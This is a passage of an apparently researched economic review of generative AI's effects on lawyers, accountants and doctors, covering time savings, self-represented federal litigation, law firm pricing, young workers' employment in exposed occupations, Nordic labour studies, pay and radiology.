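The law-student trials can help test whether this forecast is plausible. GPT-4 cut the time for four legal tasks by 19% overall. At that rate, lawyers would have to use AI for about 63% of all their work to save 12% of their hours (0.12 ÷ 0.19). Newer tools may save more per task, but the forecast also covers time spent in court, in meetings and on checking.

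| Group | Kind of figure | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers using AI (Thomson Reuters) | Forecast by the lawyers | About 12% |
| Accountants using AI (Choi and Xie) | Time moved to other work, users compared with non-users | About 8.5% |
| Clinicians who adopted AI scribes (Rotenstein and colleagues) | Counted by the record system | About 2% |
| All healthcare practitioners (Bick and colleagues) | Remembered from the past week | 1.75% |

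The last figure, for spring 2026, comes from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). It works out to 42 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over everyone, including people who do not use AI and so count as saving nothing. If a third of practitioners used AI that week, the users would have saved about two hours each. The average for a profession can therefore be several times lower than the average for its AI users without contradicting it. The figure has hardly changed since late 2024, when it was 1.54%.

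Self-reported time savings have weaknesses too. The survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same amount of work without AI, so they have to estimate something they did not experience. The answers also include time for work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, a doctor whose AI produces a three-page note might truthfully answer that writing it by hand would have taken another hour, even though without AI the doctor would have written half a page in ten minutes.

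Enthusiasm probably also leads people to overestimate the time AI saves them, as with the doctors who used ambient scribes. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% said AI had made them faster. Anthropic had left out infrequent users, so people who tried Claude and gave up were unlikely to be included. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

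Forecasts add another bias, because people tend to imagine a tool working well and forget the time spent learning it, correcting it and explaining it to colleagues. Danish researchers have linked survey answers to wage records, which at least tests whether the claimed savings affect pay and hours.

These figures are most likely to miss the time spent checking AI output. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce. Those employees can skim or build tools to monitor the agents, but a lawyer or doctor who has to sign the work has much less freedom to leave it unread.

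## Self-representation, fees and demand for lawyers

Clients, like professionals, have access to AI. A client who can get legal knowledge cheaply may do the work alone, hire a lawyer as an employee, or move the work to a cheaper law firm. Zhang and colleagues looked for all three responses in the American legal market. The researchers all work for micro1, which produces legal-AI benchmarks, but their court, household-spending and employment figures come from public records.

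### Hiring a lawyer, going alone or giving up

A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone (*pro se*) or drop the matter. Zhang and colleagues assume that people choose whichever option has the highest expected payoff. Suppose a lawyer costs $30,000 and wins half the time, while a person acting alone wins a fifth of the time and spends $10,000 worth of effort on drafting. Going alone is the best choice for claims worth between $50,000 and about $67,000. The person would drop a smaller claim and hire a lawyer for a larger one.

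If AI halves the drafting effort, the range of claims that people pursue without a lawyer widens to between $25,000 and about $83,000. Of the people who newly represent themselves, those with smaller claims would otherwise have given up, and those with larger claims would have hired a lawyer. Lawyers lose work only from the second group, so a rise in self-representation doesn't measure how much paid work they have lost.

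### The rise in federal courts

In each fiscal year from 2005 to 2022, between 9.5% and 12.1% of non-prisoner civil cases in the federal courts had a self-represented party. The share was 11.6% in 2022, 11.4% in 2023, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. Federal fiscal years end on 30 September.

Zhang and colleagues' difference-in-differences analysis compares these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts. They excluded the Northern District of Florida, where several hundred thousand short complaints about 3M earplugs had distorted the figures. They also excluded fiscal 2016, when a Supreme Court ruling led appointed lawyers to file a large number of prisoners' petitions.

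The non-prisoner share rose by 5.2 percentage points between fiscal 2022 and 2025. Relative to the prisoners' share, it rose by 6.6 points, partly because the prisoners' share fell. The prisoners' share had already been falling by about 0.2 points a year, so some of the gap would probably have opened without AI. Removing the earlier trend reduces the estimate to 5.7 points. Leaving out any one district changes the 6.6-point estimate very little.

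Most of the evidence comes from 2025, since the estimated effect was only 0.3 percentage points in 2023 and 1.5 in 2024. The share of prisoners who represent themselves is also near 90% and has little room to rise, so a shock that affected both groups equally could still raise the non-prisoner share by more points. Zhang and colleagues also compared the odds of self-representation, which allows for this. On that measure there was almost no effect in 2024, but in 2025 the odds for non-prisoners were about 1.7 times as high as they would otherwise have been.

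The rise was largest in cases where the plaintiff has to write a complaint from scratch. The table gives the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer in some of the larger categories.

| Type of case | Average, fiscal 2010–2022 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 26.1% | 38.5% |
| Other claims under federal statutes | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Real property | 20.2% | 24.7% |
| Contract | 4.2% | 6.7% |
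| Intellectual property | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Social security appeals | 6.4% | 4.0% |

Representatives with legally capped fees already handle most social security appeals, so people have less reason to represent themselves. The pattern is less clear in proportional terms, because the self-represented share grew by about 60% in contract cases but only 22% in real property cases.

### Is AI the cause?

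Two other studies found a similar rise. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million non-prisoner cases. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, used about 2.8 million filings and then examined the text of 12,842 complaints.

| Study | Who lacked a lawyer | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Either party | 11.6% in fiscal 2022 | 16.8% in fiscal 2025 | Prisoners' petitions |
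| Shah and Levy | Either party | About 11%, fiscal 2005–2022 | 16.8% in fiscal 2025 | Earlier years |
| Cohen-Sasson | The plaintiff | 11.3% before ChatGPT | 16.9% since ChatGPT | Earlier years |

All three studies rely on the same federal court records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Cohen-Sasson's 16.9% is an average over nearly three years, and the share had reached 22.3% by the last quarter. The levels differ because one official dataset counts filings, while the other also includes transferred and reopened cases.

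None of the studies proves that AI caused the rise, and Shah and Levy say so about their own. Chatbots became available to everyone at once, so there is no similar group without them to use as a comparison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship explains the figures at least as well. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts also points to rising consumer debt. The comparison with prisoners does not rule out debt as a cause, because prisoners have little access to consumer credit.

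But financial hardship does not explain the detailed figures well. People who fall behind on debts usually become defendants, yet Shah and Levy found that cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from an average of 4,650 a year before ChatGPT to 3,896 in fiscal 2025, while cases with only a self-represented plaintiff nearly doubled, from 19,705 to 39,167. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver for low income fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. In California's small-claims courts, where the plaintiff fills in a one-page form and lawyers generally may not appear, Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings.

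Georgetown Law's other explanation, that some people may have sued on their own because the government no longer would, is harder to dismiss. In 2025 the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division froze new litigation, and by October the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. This could have raised the 2025 figure, particularly in civil rights cases. It cannot explain the rise to 14.5% in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration changed. AI is probably the main cause of the 6.6-point rise, but reduced federal enforcement may account for some of it.

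The documents also contain direct evidence of AI use. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that such detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language and miss paraphrased AI text. False flags seem rare here, because Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. Missed AI text would mean that the true share is higher. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so it doesn't show how many self-represented people use AI.

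State courts handle nearly all American cases, and evidence from them is only starting to appear. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a Stanford study that found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026.

### How AI-drafted cases fare

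Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, before AI chatbots were in wide use, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal article *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

To test whether AI helps, Cohen-Sasson scored complaints on three features associated with machine-written prose: even sentence lengths, certain overused words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written without a court form, the share with high scores rose 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. The table compares high-scoring complaints from that period with the rest.

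| | High AI score | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the two sides had set out their dispute | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The 6.4% in the last row is three wins in 47 cases, which is too few to show a difference, but the gap in dismissals is statistically significant. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI adds citations, while federal judges mainly ask whether the facts make the claim plausible. Cheaper drafting may also bring in weaker cases, and a chatbot that agrees with its user may make a poor claim seem strong. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without lawyers lack procedural knowledge and have submitted court filings with invented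 citations.

Timing may explain part of the gap in dismissals. AI-style complaints became more common every year, so they are on average more recent than the others. Recent cases have an outcome only if they ended quickly, and cases that end quickly are often dismissed. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many cases are still pending but doesn't correct for this.

Shah and Levy avoid this problem by counting only cases filed at least 180 days before their data end, and only outcomes within 180 days of filing. Judges dismissed about 60% of resolved self-represented cases before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. These results are compatible with Cohen-Sasson's, because if 14% of complaints had a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate would rise by only about one point.

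The number of cases doubled while the success rate stayed stable, so more people get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these people might never have sued without AI, though they cannot be identified from the records.

AI can also help a litigant after the complaint is filed. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Brown on Agentic AI and Pro Se Federal Litigation* (2026), Matthew Brown, whom the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued, used a network of AI models and agents to do research, draft documents and prepare for depositions. The court still ruled partly for the Commission on liability, and had not decided the penalties by late September 2026. Brown concedes in his account that the case does not establish that AI can replace a lawyer.

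### Paid legal work

There is little sign that people are abandoning lawyers. Between fiscal 2022 and 2025, self-represented non-prisoner cases in the 89 districts studied by Zhang and colleagues rose from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which every party had a lawyer rose from 169,308 to 205,232. Cases with lawyers for every party were still 3% below their 2019 level.

Self-represented plaintiffs may create paid work for lawyers, because a company they sue usually has to hire one to respond. Shah and Levy found that the average self-represented case generated 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days in mid-2025, compared with 16.9 before AI. Each entry is a filing, order or other event that somebody may have to read or answer. The extra work falls on defendants and on judges, whose number only Congress can increase.

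Household spending on legal services did not fall either. In 2025 it was 12.1% above its 2010–2019 trend after inflation. This is weak evidence about whether self-representation is replacing lawyers, because federal lawsuits are a tiny part of what households buy from lawyers. If each of the roughly 19,000 additional self-represented cases had replaced a $20,000 fee, households would have spent about $380 million less, which is well under 1% of the more than $100 billion they spend on legal services each year.

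Companies face a different choice because their legal work recurs, and AI can lead them to do more of it in-house or send more of it to outside firms. Suppose an in-house contracts team costs $200,000 a year and saves $500 on each contract not sent to an outside firm. The team pays for itself at 400 contracts a year. If AI cuts the team's annual cost to $150,000, the threshold falls to 300. But if outside firms also use AI and lower their prices, so that the saving shrinks to $300 a contract, the threshold rises to 500.

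AI has so far barely changed where lawyers work. In 2024, 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry, compared with 28.7% in 2019. Sectors that adopted AI faster did not add in-house lawyers any faster. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI's poor record on whole legal assignments may be one reason, because a company that drops its outside firm needs work it can rely on. The employment data end in 2024, before AI's large improvements in 2025 and 2026, and they would not show an in-house team using AI to take on more work without hiring.

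### Higher prices with less work

The 100 law firms with the highest revenue brought in 13.0% more in 2025, according to *American Lawyer* figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. Billable hours at 50 of these firms rose only 0.1%, according to Thomson Reuters. Hourly rates at the top 100 rose by about 9%, compared with 7.3% across all the firms Thomson Reuters surveyed. With hours flat, higher rates would account for about nine of the 13 percentage points. The rest may come from fixed fees, foreign offices and the difference between the two samples.

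Midsize firms' hours grew by roughly 5% in the second half of 2025, and Thomson Reuters describes companies moving routine and moderately complex matters to cheaper firms. Standard rates were above $1,000 an hour at the top firms and around $600 at the others.

When rivals take a firm's work, raising prices can be its most profitable response. Suppose a premium firm charges all its clients the same hourly rate, and each hour of work costs it $300. Clients with 40 hours of critical work a week would pay up to $1,000 an hour, because a mistake would be very expensive. Clients with 60 hours of routine work would pay up to $600. AI then helps a cheaper firm win half of the routine work.

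| | Charging $600 an hour | Charging $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rival improves | 100 hours, $30,000 profit | 40 hours, $28,000 profit |
| After the rival improves | 70 hours, $21,000 profit | 40 hours, $28,000 profit |

At first the firm does best by charging $600. Once half the routine work has gone, a low rate no longer attracts enough extra hours to justify it, so the firm raises its rate to $1,000 and gives up the rest of that work. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which clients whose work is easy to move are more sensitive to price than those who remain.

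In the example, the firm's revenue falls from $60,000 to $40,000 and its profit from $30,000 to $28,000. Losing work to a better rival can therefore explain a higher price but not a 13% rise in revenue. The largest firms must have had another source of growth, such as more demand for the critical work.

Average hourly rates can also rise when prices stay the same. If the firm had charged $600 an hour for routine work and $1,000 for critical work from the start, losing 30 routine hours would have raised its average rate from $760 to about $829. Zhang and colleagues say the published figures cannot separate a change in prices from a change in the mix of work.

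The model also assumes that clients are less willing to allow AI on higher-stakes matters, which would give premium firms less reason to adopt it. Among 41 large firms with data, those whose junior lawyers reported the most AI integration earned $1.30 million per lawyer, while those whose junior lawyers reported the least earned $1.61 million. The correlation is modest, and junior lawyers' impressions are a rough measure of how much a firm uses AI for clients.

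### What began before generative AI

Self-representation is the only one of these trends that clearly changed direction after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Trend | Before generative AI spread | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Federal non-prisoner cases with a self-represented party | 9.5–12.1%, fiscal 2005–2022 | 16.8% in fiscal 2025 |
| Household legal spending, compared with its 2010–2019 trend | 8.7% above in 2021 | 6.6% above in 2023, 12.1% in 2025 |
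| Lawyers working in-house | Up from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019 | 29.0% in 2024 |
| Revenue of the top 100 firms, compared with its 2010–2019 trend | About 10% above in 2021 | About 11% above in 2025 |
| Large firms' patent litigation hours | Down 12%, 2019–2022 | Down a further 3% by 2025 |
| Large firms' general litigation hours | Down 1%, 2019–2022 | Up 9% by 2025 |

Most of the move to in-house work happened between 2013 and 2016. Companies were also splitting their legal work between cheaper and more expensive firms well before generative AI, so the growth of midsize firms in 2025 may largely continue an older shift. The top firms' revenue was already far above trend during the 2021 boom in corporate deals.

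Zhang and colleagues found no systematic sign that the specialties where AI models perform best lost hours faster after 2022, as would be expected if AI were already taking work from large firms. Models do relatively well at patent and tax work, but demand in both had started falling before 2022. The test is weak because benchmarks disagree about which specialties AI is good at. Real estate ranks near the bottom on Harvey's benchmark, while commercial leases rank first on a contract-review test that micro1 helped to produce. Interest rates and the number of corporate deals also affect how much work each specialty gets.

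## Employment and hiring in exposed professions

Law firms' billing hours give little sign that AI is taking lawyers' work, but a firm can keep its hours steady while it stops hiring beginners. Payroll and tax records, which can show whether that is happening, so far show no broad loss of jobs in exposed occupations. In the United States, however, employment of the youngest workers in those occupations has fallen well behind that of others their age, and economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI.

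### Young workers in American payroll data

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that employ more than 26 million people. Their sample was a fixed set of firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, followed from January 2021 to June 2026. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the GPT-4 β scores from Eloundou and colleagues. They tracked employment in each group, by age, from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

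Across all ages, employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The researchers therefore see no widespread displacement.

The pattern is different for workers aged 22 to 25. With their November 2022 employment set to 100 in every occupation, the index had risen by June 2026 to about 110 in the three least exposed groups and fallen to about 89 in the two most exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report that young workers' employment in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers. About half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so employment in the exposed ones fell by about 11%, not 19%.

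The gap has kept widening since July 2025, when it was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

Firms have mostly reduced hiring rather than dismissed people. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, by at least as much in the most exposed. Employment losses are also concentrated in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage data, people use AI to automate tasks. Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. For workers over 35, the difference was at most 1 to 2 points. Using AI to assist workers was not linked to falling employment in this way.

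These results are weaker evidence about licensed professionals than the headline suggests. Americans usually finish law school at about 25 and medical residency at around 30, so hardly any lawyers or doctors are in the youngest group. The group does include junior accountants, and the paralegals, bookkeepers and receptionists who work alongside professionals. The GPT-4 ratings also give lawyers relatively low exposure for a desk job, although Felten and colleagues rank legal services as the most exposed industry.

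### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Several things besides AI changed in 2022 and 2023, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main alternative explanations by adding information about each occupation to their comparison. The table shows the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25.

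| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote-work adverts together | −8 (not significant) |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates tend to discourage hiring. But the most rate-sensitive occupations, such as those in construction, mostly have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the comparison group more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. These points don't fully rule out interest rates as a cause, because the measure of rate sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries.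 It may miss the effect on offices whose clients borrow to buy companies or property.

One objection is that technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. However, the estimate hardly changed when the researchers left out computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they left out technology firms. These results also answer a related objection about a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive.

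A pandemic boom outside the technology industry is harder to rule out as an explanation for the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level. Relative employment had already returned to that level by November 2022. If the fall were only a correction of the boom, it should have stopped then, although firms that had over-hired could have kept cutting for a while.

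Adjusting for degrees halves the estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two explanations. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller estimate is better. Or AI may most easily supply the textbook knowledge used in occupations that employ many graduates, in which case adjusting for degrees removes part of AI's effect.

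The data cannot show whether AI or a weaker graduate job market explains the fall in employment, because the jobs most exposed to AI are largely graduate jobs. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has more than 35% graduates. The most relevant comparison for the professions is among occupations in which more than 70% of workers have degrees. Employment in those occupations fell overall, and the fall differed only slightly by exposure. A young accountant who is having trouble finding work may therefore be struggling mainly for the same reasons as other recent graduates.

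The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a national survey, than in the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2.2 points less in the survey, a difference that could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the discrepancy is concentrated in education, healthcare and public administration, and that part of it comes from a revision of the survey's population weights. ADP's sample also contains too many large firms and too few small ones.

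The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal. AI probably explains some of the gap, since other causes would not naturally make it widest where AI automates tasks. But 19% is a poor estimate of AI's effect on young workers nationwide.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

The payroll data do not show which firms use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, got more direct evidence of use by surveying Danish workers and linking their answers to tax records of their pay, hours and occupations. The surveys covered eleven highly exposed occupations, including legal professionals and accountants. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the latest survey, in late 2024.

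Most employers had accepted chatbots by then. About 43% encouraged their use and only 6% banned them, though bans persisted in work that demands factual accuracy, such as law. Where employers encouraged use, bought a company chatbot and trained their staff, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after November 2022. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users, but this gap existed before November 2022 and did not grow afterward. The study estimated effects on pay and recorded hours close to zero and ruled out effects above 2%. The same was true for people who used chatbots every day or reported saving more than an hour a day.

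Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change their total hours, hiring or dismissals relative to other workplaces. Employment of people early in their careers fell in several exposed occupations, including legal work, but it fell no faster at the workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Even the largest loss of young workers at these workplaces that is consistent with the estimates would explain about 0.14 percentage points of the 0.6-point fall in young workers' share of employment.

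Of the chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking AI output, and legal professionals mentioned writing their organisation's rules for using AI. Similarly, accountants in Choi and Xie's study moved time from data entry to client work.

The Danish method compares adopters with non-adopters, so it misses anything that affects both. For example, a law firm that has not adopted AI might still hire fewer juniors because it expects to need fewer of them in three years. That would lower legal employment without showing up as an effect of adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because nearly all non-users said AI had not affected their pay. But those answers leave out people who were never hired.

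The estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so a modest effect on lawyers or accountants alone is still possible. The March 2026 paper, which updates one first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, uses records that end in December 2024, before AI agents became common.

Chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupations, most clearly in IT support, but no other employment outcome changed. Accountants and teachers showed no such effect, which Humlum and Vestergaard attribute to the years of education those jobs require.

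### The other Nordic countries

Studies of whole populations in neighbouring countries mostly agree with the Danish results. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (2026) repeated the main American analyses with Finnish records and found no systematic displacement of young people. In Norway, Facius and Iacono, in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found no robust evidence of it up to March 2025. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, followed Norwegian private-sector jobs to February 2026 and found that employment had grown since October 2022 by 0.1% in the most exposed occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed.

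Sweden's results are more like those of the United States. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 had risen slightly. The same AI tools were available in all these countries, so the differences suggest that national hiring conditions also matter, or that the results depend on the method used.

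### Exposure scores against later employment

Two American analyses found no simple relationship between occupations' exposure scores and changes in employment. If the scores measured the risk of losing a job, employment in high-scoring occupations should have fallen.

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) used federal job counts to compare occupations with the highest and lowest scores, which were based on how well Microsoft's Copilot performed each occupation's activities. Between 2019 and 2024, employment rose by 4% in 38 high-scoring occupations and fell by about 1% in 35 low-scoring ones.

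The choice of 2019 as the starting year strongly affects the result, because ChatGPT came out three years later and most of the growth in the high-scoring occupations came before 2023. From 2022 to 2024 their employment grew by less than 2%, compared with nearly 6% in the low-scoring group. That gap isn't reliable evidence of displacement either, because many of the low-scoring jobs are manual and were still recovering from the pandemic. The paper shows that high scores did not lead to quick job losses, but it shows little more about generative AI.

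Broady and colleagues also tested Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 estimates of which occupations computers could take over. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones. This modest relationship depends on how the changes are averaged, because the high-risk group includes both fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, and telemarketers, whose numbers fell by 51%.

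The economist Levanon used the newer federal figures for 2025 and adjusted for industry, so that an occupation would not appear to shrink just because its industry did. Across 29 groups of white-collar occupations, employment growth in 2023–25 had a correlation of +0.28 with the exposure index by Felten and colleagues and +0.05 with the score by Eloundou and colleagues. Levanon concludes that the rankings identify the wrong jobs and that studies using them may miss real effects.

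That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because with only 29 data points, a correlation of +0.05 is compatible with a true value between about −0.3 and +0.4. A moderate negative relationship therefore remains possible. The groups are also all white-collar, and leaving out the least exposed jobs tends to weaken any correlation.

Levanon's detailed figures are more informative than the correlations. They show annual growth relative to the average job, after the industry adjustment.

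| Occupation | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Human resources specialists | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |

Levanon attributes the pattern to differences in how completely an employer can reduce a job to a process that someone else can specify and check. If software takes over a records clerk's routine tasks, little of the job is left, whereas a lawyer who loses the same share of tasks still has to exercise judgement and take responsibility. Levanon therefore expects paralegals and junior analysts to be affected before the professionals they support.

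This theory fits the table fairly well, though Levanon developed it partly from the same results. Secretaries fit it less neatly, and Levanon suggests that earlier software had already removed their routine work. The method cannot separate the effects of AI from those of offshoring or of employers correcting their pandemic hiring. It also compares federal data across years, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics advises against, and the 2023–25 figures include little data from 2025.

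Employers may also respond to AI by changing what a job involves, which fixed scores for each occupation would miss. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, had a language model rate how exposed to AI the tasks were in 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. The average exposure of advertised work fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about half of the decline came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and another 39% came from firms listing less exposed tasks for similar jobs. A paralegal job advertised in 2025 may involve less drafting than the same job in 2021, even though its occupation's exposure score is unchanged.

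Differences between firms may matter more for hiring than differences between occupations. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the share prices of 1,784 listed companies followed weekly growth in the use of AI agents. Companies one standard deviation more sensitive to that growth had 2.1% lower growth in job adverts over the next six months. After Anthropic released a much more capable version of its programming agent in September 2025, the difference was 4.7%. The decline was in junior and mid-level jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. Occupational exposure scores predicted little.

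This is the most recent evidence of reduced hiring and covers the period when agents came into wide use, but it is indirect. Investors may mark down a company for other reasons that also lead it to hire less, and job adverts are only a proxy for jobs. The measure also leaves out most law firms and the largest accounting firms, which are partnerships without listed shares. The health industry had the largest estimate, at 7.5%, but the standard stock-market classification of that industry includes drug and device makers as well as hospitals.

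### Lawyers, accountants and doctors

American legal employment reached a record high in October 2026, after months of strong growth. The sector added 2,400 jobs that month, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*, which reports seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 5,100 jobs added in June were the largest increase in more than two years, according to Law360's *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'*.

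These figures rule out a collapse, but they count everyone who works in legal services, from partners to receptionists. They also leave out in-house lawyers, whose share of the profession has barely changed since 2019. Growth could mean that cheaper work is bringing in more clients, as in the elasticity example, or that AI has not yet saved much labour, and the total doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

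The same caution applies to the growth Levanon's table shows for lawyers. If a law firm with 100 lawyers and 100 support staff cuts the support staff to 90, its total employment falls by 5%, and its lawyers grow by about 5% relative to the firm even though their number hasn't changed. Adjusting for industry has a similar effect across the sector, so part of the lawyers' apparent acceleration could come from law firms employing fewer other people.

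Law school graduates from the class of 2025 had near-record employment rates, according to Law360's *Law Grad Employment Remains High As BigLaw Drives Hires*. Large firms hired more of them than any other type of employer, while federal government hiring fell sharply. Large American firms usually recruit through summer programmes and make many hiring decisions about two years before graduates start. Much of the hiring of the class of 2025 therefore reflects what firms expected in 2023, when GPT-4 was new. If firms have since decided that they need fewer juniors, the effect would show up in the classes of 2027 and 2028.

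The evidence for accountants is thinner and more mixed. The Danish study found no significant effect on their pay or employment. In the American federal figures, however, bookkeeping clerks went from growth to decline, which Levanon attributes to software that reconciles accounts. Junior accountants do this reconciliation at the month-end close, so a firm could need fewer of them even if it still needs as many people to review and sign the accounts. The payroll data on workers aged 22 to 25 would include this effect but cannot isolate it.

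Medicine is harder still to assess with these methods. Levanon's industry adjustment only works for occupations spread across several industries, so it leaves out most healthcare jobs. The Danish survey included no medical occupation. The number of doctors would respond slowly anyway, because it depends on how many training places hospitals offered years earlier. Any early effect is more likely to appear among medical secretaries and billing staff, whose work is closer to the clerical jobs that are shrinking, but growing demand for care could easily hide it.

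### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations at any age, although fewer openings for young workers might be expected to lower their pay. The data exclude bonuses, which are a large part of pay in some professional firms.

Averages can hide changes in what employers pay for, such as schooling. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses American survey data up to June 2026 to compare the quarter of occupations most exposed on the original index by Felten and colleagues with the least exposed quarter. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. That return has since fallen by about half a percentage point relative to the least exposed occupations. A fall of that size would reduce the pay gap for three extra years of schooling from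 about 25% to about 23%.

The value of an extra year of experience also rose for people about three years into their careers and fell for those with 25 years behind them. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge easier to obtain and practical judgement scarcer, while making some veterans' routines obsolete. This would make a first job more valuable even as it became harder to get.

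The comparison is between people in the same occupation, which limits what it shows about licensed work. Nearly all lawyers have a law degree, so their schooling varies little. The comparison is more relevant to accounting, where some people stop at a bachelor's degree and others complete the extra study for a licence.

### Radiology

Radiologists have worked with AI longer than most other professionals. Their tools are mostly older, non-generative systems, which classify or mark features in an image instead of writing text. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better than they could.

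Such software cut the number of readings by 44% in the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women to that procedure or to one in which software first rated each scan for risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest rating. The first results, published in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023, showed 46,345 readings with AI against 83,231 without it. Radiologists also found more cancers with AI, 244 against 203.

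Radiologists have remained in demand. In an essay for the magazine *Works in Progress*, Deena Mousa reported that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Average pay was about $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015, or roughly 10% more after inflation.

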